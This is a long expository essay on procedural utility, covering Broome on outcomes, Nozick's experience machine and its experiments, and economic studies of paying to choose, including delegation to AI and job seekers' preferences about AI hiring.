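The preference for a procedure has now become an ordinary preference about outcomes, so the doctor prefers the coin and meets all four conditions. The mother can also refuse a second toss, because Abigail would already be getting the treat after a fair draw.

The philosopher John Broome defended this reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991), but he saw that it needs a limit. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, so they are not transitive.

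Maurice can avoid circular preferences by splitting one outcome in two. Staying home after turning down Rome is dull but respectable, while staying home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. He then has a consistent ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. But anyone with circular preferences can do this, so transitivity would no longer rule out any preferences.

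Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may count staying at home as two different outcomes if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who can't give such a reason must count it as one outcome, so his preferences remain inconsistent.

"After a fair draw" passes the test if fairness is a good reason to prefer something, and Broome thinks it is. He holds that some people have claims to a good, and that fairness requires treating equal claims equally. One kidney can't satisfy both patients' claims, but a draw at least gives each patient an equal chance. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that letting the kidney go to waste would also treat the patients equally, so an account like Broome's has to weigh fairness against the good the kidney would do.

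The rule requires us to know which preferences are reasonable before we can tell whether someone is consistent. Broome accepts this and uses it to argue against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. According to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, his argument doesn't refute that view, because standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the person choosing. A theorist who leaves out Maurice's dread of cowardice has therefore described the wrong problem.

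Broome's rule is too strict for finding out what people actually prefer, because it counts only the features they should respond to. A superstitious patient may refuse an operation on Friday the 13th, and anyone predicting his choice has to include the date, however bad his reason is. Varying one feature while holding the rest fixed is more suitable here, since it tests whether people do respond to that feature.

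The figure of 1.2 also cannot be measured in the same way as the utility of the holidays. That would require lotteries with various chances that patient 1 wins a fair draw between the two patients. But nobody can offer the doctor a 90 percent chance of this outcome, because in a fair draw patient 1's chance is 50 percent. Bradley and Stefánsson question whether any redescription can capture the preference for the coin without contradiction. In a second treatment of the case, they leave open whether to refine the outcomes or to give up the condition that the preference violates.

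### Moral rules as aims

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about whether every moral rule can be restated as an aim to bring about the best outcome. Suppose a rule forbids a woman to break a promise even if breaking it would stop two other people from breaking theirs. If she aimed instead to minimise broken promises, she would break hers.

James Dreier showed in the 1990s how to restate such rules by giving each person her own ranking of outcomes. If the woman counts her own broken promise as −3 and each of the other two as −1, keeping her promise leads to −2 and breaking it to −3, so the aim now agrees with the rule. Douglas Portmore generalises this method by letting whatever makes an act right or wrong according to the rule affect how good the outcome is. He thinks the result combines the rule's verdicts with the attractive idea that it is never wrong to bring about what one has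 most reason to want.

Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that the recipe has limits. Some people believe in tragic dilemmas, in which everything a person can do is wrong. No ranking can give that result, because among a few options at least one is as good as any other, and someone who aims for the best outcome may choose it. If "best" has to mean the same for everyone, the rule about promises doesn't fit either, because it requires each person to give special weight to her own promises.

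Where the recipe works, both versions permit and forbid the same acts, but they can explain those acts differently. The woman may keep her promise because she owes it to her friend, or because she wants to avoid the bad outcome of having broken it. Observers who see only her choices can't tell which reason she acted on.

### What a model still has to include

Frey and colleagues face the same objection, and they concede that procedural utility is an outcome if "outcome" means anything people value. They compare it to transaction costs, such as the cost of finding a trading partner and agreeing on a contract. These were always costs, but economists could explain more once they counted them separately.

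A model that leaves out the value people place on a fair draw can mispredict their choices, but it makes the same predictions whether the draw is counted as part of the outcome or part of the procedure. Suppose a hospital models its doctors' preferences using only which of two patients gets a kidney and how long the decision takes. Picking either patient directly has a utility of 1, and tossing a coin takes a minute, which lowers utility by 0.01. The model assigns the toss a utility of 0.99, so it predicts that doctors will skip it. If doctors in fact value a fair draw at 0.2, the toss has a utility of 1.19 and they will take the extra minute. The hospital can correct the model by adding the draw's value to either the outcome or the procedure. Adjusting the utilities of the two allocations wouldn't work, because the toss would still be assigned their average minus 0.01, which is always less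 than the utility of the better allocation.

The hospital also can't include every detail of what happened, because utilities over whole histories can fit any behaviour. It has to decide which features matter and then check whether they predict new choices. If the doctors value fair draws in themselves, they should also want one when two equally sick patients need the last bed. If they let the receptionist choose instead, the hospital was probably wrong about why they tossed the coin.

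## Why people refuse the experience machine

The doctor who would toss a coin in secret cares about something that nobody will feel. To find out whether people generally care about such things, philosophers have imagined a machine that gives a person any experience she wants and cuts her off from everything else. Most people who read the original description say they would not enter it, but there is much less agreement about why.

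### Nozick's machines

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you actually floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, forget that you were in the tank, and come out briefly to choose the next two years. Anyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

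Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no fact about whether someone who had spent years in the tank was brave or kind. Finally, they want contact with something deeper than a world that other people designed.

Someone might refuse the experience machine because they care about their actions, which belong to a trajectory, or about their character, which is closer to a world state. A refusal alone doesn't show which. Nozick tried to separate these reasons by imagining two more machines. A *transformation machine* would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, but he was sure that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine. A *result machine* would bring about in the world whatever you would have brought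 about yourself. With all three machines you would have the experiences, the character and the results, so any remaining reluctance would have to concern who had produced them. Nozick expected some reluctance to remain because he thought people want to live their lives themselves.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the choice to plug in permanent and put friendly beings from another galaxy in charge of the machines. He had no objection to a short visit. He also described an artist who is deceived without any machine. She is proud of her work, but the critics who praise it snigger at it in private, her husband has secret affairs and her children detest her. She never finds out. He thought few parents would wish such a life on a child, however happy it felt.

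### From refusal to reality

Crisp summed up the argument's reputation in the New Statesman (2025), writing that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish". Dan Weijers, a New Zealand philosopher who has run many of the experiments on the machine, listed 28 scholars who treated the argument as a refutation of hedonism.

As a strict proof it fails. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't is making a mistake, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The better version of the argument, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out premise by premise, relies on two inferences to the best explanation:

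1. The machine would give people much better experiences, yet the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of that is that reality is good for people in itself.
4. Therefore hedonism is false.

The second step is a claim about what people prefer, and the third is a claim about well-being. The experiments mostly test the first two steps.

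### How many people refuse

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers reports that 66 of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students (84 percent) preferred reality when given Nozick's 1974 version. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. In 2018, Hindriks and Douven found that 71 percent of participants refused the machine when given a shorter description of it.

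Many of these people didn't accept the terms of the offer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 percent of the students who refused in Weijers's study rejected something Nozick had stipulated, such as that the machine works perfectly. By Weijers's count, another 10 percent imagined things the description didn't include, such as a frightening machine. One objection in the encyclopedia is that some of these students only called the machine unnatural, which is close to one of Nozick's own reasons. But even if we drop both groups and keep everyone who accepted, about 37 students refused and 13 accepted. Misreading the offer therefore explains only part of the majority, at least if the students' stated reasons were their real ones. Weijers warns that people often make up reasons for a gut feeling afterwards.

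Philosophers are no better than lay people at following the instructions. Löhr found in 2018 that 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had similar trouble with the scenario, compared with 39 percent of lay people. One philosopher could not ignore "my husband and son", and another thought a girlfriend would be sad. Philosophers were also only slightly more consistent than lay people when Löhr gave them several versions of the machine. They may have a bias of their own, since their textbooks have long presented refusal as the right answer.

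Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. Swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank, so part of the resistance to the machine may be a dislike of strange technology. But the pill also leaves people in the real world, where they perceive the same things and only feel better about them. If that explains the higher acceptance, the result supports Nozick. The pill differs from the machine in both ways, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

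### Starting inside the machine

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the question. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, then people who discover they are already inside one should want to leave. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010. His participants read a story in which an official tells them they have been living in a machine because of a mix-up: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was" (quoted in the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine*, 2022). They could return to their real life, or stay and have their memory of the conversation erased.

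De Brigard varied what participants learned about their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the first three results below, and Weijers's 2014 notes give the fourth.

| Real life outside the machine | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| No description | 54% | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
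| Not at all like life so far | 41% | 59% |

The prison result is the most striking but the least informative, because even someone who cares a great deal about reality might prefer a comfortable illusion to prison. Nozick had also asked readers not to compare the machine with very bad alternatives.

The Monaco result is harder to explain, because leaving would bring both reality and, presumably, a more enjoyable life. Nozick and a hedonist should both expect people to leave, but half of them stayed. De Brigard argues that people are reluctant to give up the life they have been living, whether or not it is real. If he is right, the same reluctance could keep people out of Nozick's machine. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) names risk aversion as another possible influence.

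These samples were small, though. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) reports 24 students for each of the first three cases, so one student is the difference between 54 and 50 percent. Also, if people cared only about keeping their familiar life, we would expect far fewer than half to leave it for a reality they knew nothing about.

### Bias or attachment?

*Status quo bias* is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random as a reward, and only about 10 percent accepted an offer to swap. In another study, two groups of electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability, one of which was marked as their group's current combination. About 60 percent of each group preferred the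 one marked as current, and only 6 percent preferred the other group's.

The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine for Monaco means losing everyone you know, whereas people have no history with a mug they got five minutes ago. He ran a version that stressed having to start life anew, with a more varied sample from two countries, and 71 percent stayed in the machine, compared with 59 percent in De Brigard's similar case. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have exaggerated the apparent bias, but thinks that some bias remains.

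Weijers considers a preference for the familiar irrational when people value a thing beyond its usefulness, in the broadest sense. In his example, a parent sensibly keeps a child's first shoes because of the joy they bring, but keeping them would be irrational if something else would bring more joy. A critic of hedonism would not accept joy as the measure. Velleman thought people could have reasonable preferences about their trajectories, and someone who wants to continue her marriage and the work she has begun may have one, even if it leads her to refuse both the machine and Monaco.

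### Choosing for a stranger

In a 2014 paper, Weijers tried to reduce the pull of the familiar by asking about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and he won't remember choosing. About 80 students judged which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effect on anyone else, and 55 percent chose the machine.

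Acceptance was about 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's version. In the 2018 talk, Weijers divided the gap between three changes:

- removing distracting details from the description: 16 points
- asking about a stranger instead of oneself: 12 points
- giving the stranger a past that was half machine and half reality: 12 points

The last change tests status quo bias most directly. It also made a difference of about 12 points in an earlier round in 2011, when 60 percent of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past and 48 percent of 93 chose it for a stranger without one. If choosing for someone else also weakens the bias, as Weijers believes, the bias accounts for up to 24 of the 40 points. But 45 percent still told Boris to give up a far more enjoyable life for a real one.

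Weijers also changed Nozick's question from whether you would plug in to what would be best for Boris. Someone could think the machine would be better for Boris and for herself but still refuse it, because people want more than their own good. Some of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from asking about well-being instead of preference, rather than from removing a bias.

### Staying for other people

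In the 2018 study, Weijers tested whether people stay in reality for the sake of their relationships. Participants imagined being offered a permanent place in a machine they had already tried. Life inside would be vastly more enjoyable and free of illness, and they would meet improved versions of their favourite people, but nobody real. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42 percent said that accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines, so the participants would lose touch with them whatever they chose. Of these 101, 68 percent accepted.

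Weijers concludes that reality is only about half as attractive without existing relationships, since the share who refused fell from 58 to 32 percent. This does little to support hedonism. The machine's version of a participant's sister would be better company than the real one, and participants had instructions to ignore effects on their families. If a participant followed those instructions and still refused because of her sister, she wanted something other than a better experience. She may care about her sister rather than about contact with reality in general.

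The result has other possible explanations. Participants may have been unable to ignore their families' feelings, as some of Löhr's philosophers were. They may also have taken the fact that everyone they knew had chosen the machine as a recommendation. But the 32 percent who still refused would have left nobody behind by plugging in, so relationships can't be the whole explanation either.

Weijers also found that people were more likely to accept the machine in the first version if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression would make sense, since someone who feels miserable has more to gain from the machine.

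Hedonists can also explain refusal by saying that the thought of plugging in is itself unpleasant. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the preference for reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this assumes psychological hedonism, which the refusals seem to contradict, and has to credit people with unconscious desires. It accepts the weaker claim that distress at the thought of plugging in may influence readers even though Nozick told them to ignore it, just as people put off going to the dentist even when they know it will do them good.

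### Two lives that feel the same

In all these versions, people decide whether to give up a life or a pleasure. Several philosophers have tried to avoid the resulting complications by comparing two finished lives that feel exactly the same. Nobody moves from one life to the other, so there is no status quo to protect. Crisp described a life rich in love, courage and scientific discovery, and a second life with all the same experiences inside a machine. Eden Lin argued in 2016 that the first life is better for the person living it, and that hedonism is false because hedonists must deny this.

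Shelly Kagan had already made the same kind of comparison without a machine. As Weijers and Nicholls retell his case, two businessmen die believing that they had loving families, successful companies and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen enough to soon bankrupt the company. A hedonist would judge the two lives equally good for the men who lived them, as with the coached essay (A) and the secretly ghostwritten one (C).

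Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested a comparison of this kind. He gave 81 people recruited online a new version of the Boris story. In it, Boris's best experiences have come equally from the machine and from reality, and he will die unless he chooses one of two new lives, one in the machine and one in reality. The two lives would be equally long and happy. Seventy-three people (90 percent) said he should choose the real one. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

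Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two options. If so, the eight votes for the machine mean that at most about 16 of the 81 participants were indifferent. He had also asked everyone to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 who rejected the machine wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

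People who see no difference may not split evenly, however. Weijers and Nicholls argue that even a convinced hedonist should choose the real life, because it costs nothing and she might be wrong about hedonism. They call this the *freebie problem*. In their example, both lives score 7 out of 10 for experience, but the real life scores 9 for contact with reality and the machine life scores 1. Suppose a hedonist is 95 percent sure that only experience counts, and gives the other 5 percent to the view that a life is worth the average of its two scores. The lives' expected values are then

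Real life: 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 8 = 7.05

Machine life: 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 4 = 6.85

She chooses the real life, though she barely believes that reality matters. If the machine life felt slightly better, at 7.3, its expected value would be about 7.14 and she would switch. In *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, Buscicchi (2021) rejects the comparison of identical lives for this reason.

The freebie problem is a weakness in tests that compare two options differing in only one feature. A person may prefer the option with the extra feature because it matters to her, or because she is unsure what is good for her and loses nothing by including it. To rule out the second explanation, an experimenter has to make people give up something else they value to get the feature, and see whether they still want it.

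The problem is less serious when people judge which life is better than when they choose between lives. If asked which life was better, the hedonist in the example could say that the two were almost certainly equal. Few people say this about Kagan's two businessmen. But Rowland asked what Boris should choose, so his participants' explanations are stronger evidence than the 90 percent figure.

In Rowland's version of the Boris study, where the two lives were equally happy, 10 percent chose the machine. In Weijers's version, where the machine was vastly more enjoyable, 55 percent did. Rowland thinks many people value reality but would trade it for a large enough gain in pleasure. The size of the shift is uncertain because the studies used different participants and Rowland had changed other details of the story. When the lives are equally happy, people can choose reality as a precaution without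 giving up any pleasure. That can't explain the 45 percent who chose reality in Weijers's version, where doing so meant giving up a great deal of pleasure.

Weijers and Nicholls propose a cleaner test. Participants would rate two lives from 1 to 10 by how good each was for the person living it. One person spent his whole life in a machine with very good experiences, and the other lived in reality with only slightly good ones. Participants could give both lives the same score without having to say outright that there was no difference, and any who rated the real life higher would be doing so despite its clearly worse experiences.

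### When the label changes the feeling

Nozick's machine makes people forget that they plugged in, so that the knowledge won't spoil their pleasure. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, show how much such knowledge can matter. They had 492 students at German universities exchange answers to a series of questions with an online partner. Other people, or a language model playing invented students, had written the partner's answers in advance. The students then chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

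Students who discussed personal topics with a partner they believed was human felt closer to the partner when an AI had written the answers (average closeness 4.48) than when a person had (3.85). The AI's answers revealed more about feelings and relationships, which may explain the difference. There was no significant difference when the topics were superficial. Other students had the same personal conversations but believed that the partner was an AI. They felt less close on average, whether an AI or a person had written the answers, at 3.72 compared with 4.17 for those who believed that the partner was human.

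The paper's full title adds that the AI did better "only when labelled as human". The AI's lead was statistically significant only under that label, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the label changed the size of the lead (p = 0.155). The evidence that the label affected closeness itself is stronger.

Believing that their partner was an AI made students feel less close to him. Since closeness is a feeling, this doesn't show that people value a partner less if he isn't real, so the study isn't a small version of the experience machine. The students who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote shorter answers, so they may have put less into the conversation and got less out of it. A hedonist would expect all of this, since she already accepts that beliefs affect how life feels, and she could point out that the students who felt closest had been fooled.

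To show that reality matters apart from experience, researchers would have to keep the feeling the same and change only whether students were talking to a person or an AI. They could tell students afterwards who had written the answers and ask which conversation they would rather have had. If a student had felt closer to the AI but would rather have talked to the person, her preference would be based on something other than her experience.

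### From preference to well-being

The experiments are evidence against the view that people care only about how life feels. Some people refuse large gains in pleasure in every version, including those in which they have no familiar life to leave and those in which they leave no one behind. But Nozick overestimated how many would refuse, and "contact with reality" is too general a description of what they want. Many seem to want to be with particular people or to continue their own lives, and many would give up contact with reality for enough pleasure.

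People's refusal to enter the experience machine is not enough to show that well-being depends on more than experience. A hedonist can reply, as she can to the surveys of choice and expected happiness, that people want some things that do them no good. She can also appeal to Crisp's evolutionary explanation of why authenticity seems valuable in itself.

Judgements about Boris and the businessmen bear on well-being more directly than refusals to enter the machine do, because they concern how good a life is for someone. But people may be judging something other than well-being. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the real life in Crisp's comparison seems better because it does some good in the world, which makes it morally better but not necessarily better for the person. This objection applies less to the businessmen, since both could have done the same good for other people. Disgust at the family's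 behaviour may still make the deceived man's life look worse than it was for him.

In a 2021 study, Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant pleasure but no imaginary world. Only 5.3 percent of her participants, at a Chinese university, called it a good future that people should try to achieve. They may have thought that such lives would be bad for those living them, or that humanity ought to do something better with its time. Only the first thought contradicts hedonism about well-being.

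Opponents of hedonism disagree about whether plugging in is good for the people who would choose it. On the simple desire-satisfaction view, the machine is good for someone who wants only the experiences it provides, and bad for someone who also wants to live in the real world. Nozick rejected this view. He thought contact with reality was important whether or not people wanted it, and that they wanted it because it was important. The 16 percent of Weijers's students who accepted the 1974 machine were wrong about their own good on Nozick's view, but may have been right on the desire-satisfaction view.

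## Do people pay for a procedure when the outcome is the same?

Experiments on the right to decide use real money, though usually no more than a few dollars. Participants can give some of it up to get the procedure they want. This reduces a problem with the experience machine thought experiment, in which people don't have to live with their answer.

The *intrinsic value of choice* is what a person would pay to decide for themselves when deciding brings no better result. It is hard to measure because deciding usually does bring a better result. For example, a customer who pays to order her own meal instead of letting the waiter choose may only want to avoid a dish she dislikes.

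### Removing the benefit of deciding

Economists have often inferred the value of autonomy by elimination. If self-employed people accept lower pay than they could earn elsewhere, and nothing else explains it, perhaps they like being their own boss. But an unexplained pay gap can also come from poor measurement or a benefit nobody thought to include. Asking people how much they value freedom doesn't solve the problem, since they will probably think of the good things freedom gets them.

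An experimenter can instead measure the practical benefit of deciding and subtract it. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz did this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They paired participants and gave one member of each pair the right to choose a project and set the effort that went into it. She could keep this right or hand it to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort her partner would have to make for her to hand it over. At that minimum, keeping the right and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

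Each arrangement was in effect a lottery with known chances of known payments. Later in the experiment, participants priced these lotteries with no decision right attached. Suppose a participant values the lottery from keeping control at 100 points and the lottery from giving it up at 115. She had treated the two as equally good when the first came with control, so control must have been worth 15 points to her. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the decision right by this measure.

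Their game was complicated, and the decision also affected the partner's earnings. A participant who kept the right to decide may have wanted power over someone else, or may have disliked depending on a stranger's effort.

### Two equally good lotteries

In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp removed the benefit beforehand by finding options that a person liked equally. They began with two lotteries. Lottery A gave a 25 percent chance of 600 points and a 75 percent chance of 1,600 points. Lottery B gave 600 points or X points, with equal probability. Each participant chose between A and B ten times, and the computer changed X each time.

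Average payment from A: ¼ × 600 + ¾ × 1,600 = 1,350

Average payment from B: ½ × 600 + ½ × X

A and B have equal averages when X is 2,100. B is riskier, so a cautious person will take it only when X is higher. If she takes A when X is 2,300 and B when X is 2,310, she must be nearly indifferent between them at those values. The computer picked each X to make the answer as informative as possible, and it used some of the ten choices to check whether the participant was consistent.

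In the second step, the participant saw lottery A alongside the version of B that she liked equally. She could choose between them herself at a price p, or let an anonymous participant choose for her at no charge. The other person received a fixed payment and had no stake in the result. She faced ten such offers, with prices between −600 and 600 points. A negative price was a bonus for choosing. If U(A) is the value of lottery A to her and d is the value of deciding, then

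Choosing herself: U(A) + d − p

Letting someone else choose: U(A)

U(A) appears in both lines because she likes the two lotteries equally, so she is indifferent between choosing and delegating when p equals d. Someone who cares only about her winnings has a d of zero, so she will delegate at any positive price and choose for any bonus.

Of 1,422 people who took part online, 53.8 percent were willing to pay to choose, 19.1 percent put no value on it either way, and 27.1 percent were willing to pay not to choose. The average price was 67 points, or 5.0 percent of lottery A's average payment. Those who wanted to choose would pay 184 points on average, and those who wanted to avoid it would pay 119:

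0.538 × 184 − 0.271 × 119 ≈ 67

The median was 12 points, so people who cared strongly about choosing raised the average considerably. The sums were tiny, since ten points were worth less than a penny. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with Swiss students and higher stakes, the average price was 43 points, about 22 centimes, and the median was zero.

The result depends on participants being indifferent between the lotteries. Those who kept the choice picked A 49.3 percent of the time and B 50.7 percent of the time. An even split is weak evidence by itself, because half the participants could have strongly preferred A and the other half B. The stronger evidence is that participants with a higher X in lottery B were no more likely to pick B. They would have been if the first step had often made B too generous. About half the participants had answered the first ten questions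 very consistently, so their indifference points were the most precise. They were willing to pay 5.6 percent of the lottery's average payment, slightly more than participants overall. The researchers estimate that picking the better lottery could have gained them less than 1 percent.

The amount participants would pay was unrelated to five standard questionnaire measures of autonomy and control, such as how much control people feel they have over their lives. Someone can feel free without caring who picks a lottery, so these measures need not be related to the amount. But the lack of a relationship is a reason not to treat the amount as a measure of how much a person values autonomy in general.

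Freundt and Herz extended this research to nine countries in *A cross-country study of preferences for choice autonomy* (2025). Such comparisons could help explain why firms are more centralised in some countries than in others. Where firms are more centralised, people may care less about making decisions, or local managers may have less to gain from making them.

### Replacing the other person with a coin

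Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which a coin, rather than another participant, would choose between the lotteries. The average price fell by half.

| | Online, another person chooses | Students, another person chooses | Online, a coin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,422 | 123 | 195 |
| Average price of choosing | 67 points | 43 points | 33 points |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
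| Put no value on it | 19.1% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 22.8% | 31.3% |

Among the 97 most consistent participants in the coin version, the average price was 15 points, not significantly different from zero. People may therefore pay in large part to avoid having someone else decide for them, rather than to decide for themselves.

Attitudes to randomness could also explain the results. Earlier experiments found that some people pay to have a random device choose between options they find hard to rank. A stranger whose choice nobody can predict is much like a random device, so participants who paid to delegate may have wanted a random draw, and those who paid to choose may have wanted to avoid one. The researchers say their experiment cannot rule this out. But if randomness were all that mattered, people should pay about as much to avoid the coin as to avoid the stranger.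 The comparison is imperfect because participants knew the coin's odds and could only guess at the stranger's, but the odds shouldn't matter to someone who likes both lotteries equally.

People also seem to mind less when an AI system decides for them than when another person does. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, let participants delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the delegate performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers conclude that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to keep control.

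These participants could gain from a good decision, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of deciding as cleanly as the two lotteries do. Someone who makes a forecast herself instead of delegating it may think she is an exception to the average. Overconfidence could explain why participants delegated too little to both people and AI, but it doesn't obviously explain why they delegated less to people.

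When a decision affects others, people may also delegate to avoid responsibility. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked participants to choose between real donations that would buy either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. The participants' own pay didn't depend on the choice. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants handed over the decision more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another participant.

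Participants also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly if they could delegate to it, especially when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think people talk themselves into trusting the AI so that they can hand over the decision with a clear conscience. An opaque system makes this easier, because it is hard to show that their trust is misplaced.

### Paying not to choose

More than a quarter of the participants in the lottery experiment would pay to avoid choosing, and in other settings this is the more common preference. In *The Value of Choice*, Grüner and Rohde offered a large sample of Germans three lotteries, one of them already selected. Participants could accept the selected lottery or reject it and choose between the other two, and they tended to accept it. In a statistical model of their choices, the average value of making the extra choice was negative, though it was positive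 for about 41 percent of participants.

This experiment and the Swiss one offered people different things, so their results may not conflict. The Germans who wanted to choose had to turn down a lottery that someone had already selected for them, and then make another decision. Some may have taken the selected lottery as a recommendation or kept it out of habit. Others may have wanted to finish the task sooner.

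Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025), in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, show how much the effort of choosing can matter. In each of 18 investment problems, participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out or accept a stranger's choice for free. They didn't know what the stranger had chosen, only that the stranger usually made the same choices as most people.

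Some participants had already solved all 18 problems, and if they kept control, the experimenters would simply carry out their earlier choice. They let Pat decide 31 percent of the time. Others were seeing the problems for the first time and had to choose if they kept control. They let Pat decide 55 percent of the time. Another group had already solved the problems but had to choose again to keep control. They let Pat decide 46 percent of the time. The fee and the information about Pat were the same for everyone, so the difference must come from what participants had to do to keep control.

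People can therefore value making a choice themselves even when they would pay little to keep it, or would pay to give it up. Suppose a participant would pay 10 cents to have her own way and 15 cents to avoid thinking about the problem. She will give up the decision even though she values control. An employer who wants to predict whether she will delegate needs only the net figure of −5 cents. But that figure would be misleading if the employer could spare her the work, for instance by remembering what she chose last time.

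People also give up choice when it costs too much. The psychologist Daniel DeCaro and colleagues reported in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (2020) that participants traded freedom of choice for smaller financial losses. They may still have valued choosing, but they cared more about the money. This is evidence that people won't protect control at any price. It is consistent with the 5 percent that Freundt and colleagues measured, because someone who would pay 5 percent of a lottery's value to choose should give up the choice to avoid losing 10 percent.

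### When someone else decides about you

Investors can usually choose whether to delegate a decision, but job applicants have to leave it to the employer. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would want an employer to use to judge them. Each person made eight such choices. The descriptions stated who made the decision, whether the system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants, and whether it had an independent bias audit. They also stated whether applicants received an explanation, could ask for a human evaluation from the start, and could have a human review a rejection.

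The researchers randomised each feature separately, so they could estimate how much each one raised the chance that participants would choose a system:

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human decides with AI help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
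| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive an explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent party audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants thus valued having a human decide about as much as preventing 20 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified people. But they may have expected the human to catch mistakes that the stated error rate left out, so this result alone doesn't show that they valued the procedure for its own sake.

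Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether people valued safeguards more when the system made more mistakes. If applicants want an appeal only to reverse wrongful rejections, for example, they should value it more when there are more of them.

If applicants expect an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, they should expect it to spare 5 qualified applicants in every 100 when the system's error rate is 10 percent, and 15 when it is 30 percent. Sparing 20 in every 100 was worth 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points each, so the appeal should add about 7 points at the low error rate and 21 at the high one.

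The value of an appeal hardly changed with the error rate. Because failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none, the researchers used an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out a change big enough to matter. They had decided beforehand that a change of less than 5 points would be negligible. The data ruled out anything larger for appeals, bias audits and the option of a human evaluation. For appeals, they ruled out even a change of 3 points.

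By the same simple calculation, a rise of less than 3 points would mean that applicants expected appeals to reverse only about a tenth of wrongful rejections. At an error rate of 20 percent, appeals would then save 2 qualified applicants in every 100, which is worth about 3 points. More than 12 of the appeal's 15.6 points would remain unexplained.

The calculation assumes that applicants trust appeals equally at every error rate. But they may expect a company with a bad system to run bad appeals. If so, lower trust could cancel out the greater need for an appeal. Some may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. Or applicants may simply have counted the attractive features in each description without working out how those features would combine.

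Human involvement failed the equivalence test. It raised the chance of choosing a system by 28.5 percentage points at a 10 percent error rate, 28.9 at 20 percent and 23.9 at 30 percent. The drop at the highest error rate is the opposite of what we would expect if applicants wanted humans mainly to correct errors. However, the drop was not significant under another common statistical model, so it is not good evidence that human involvement becomes less valuable as errors increase. We can't tell from these data how the value of human involvement depends on the error rate.

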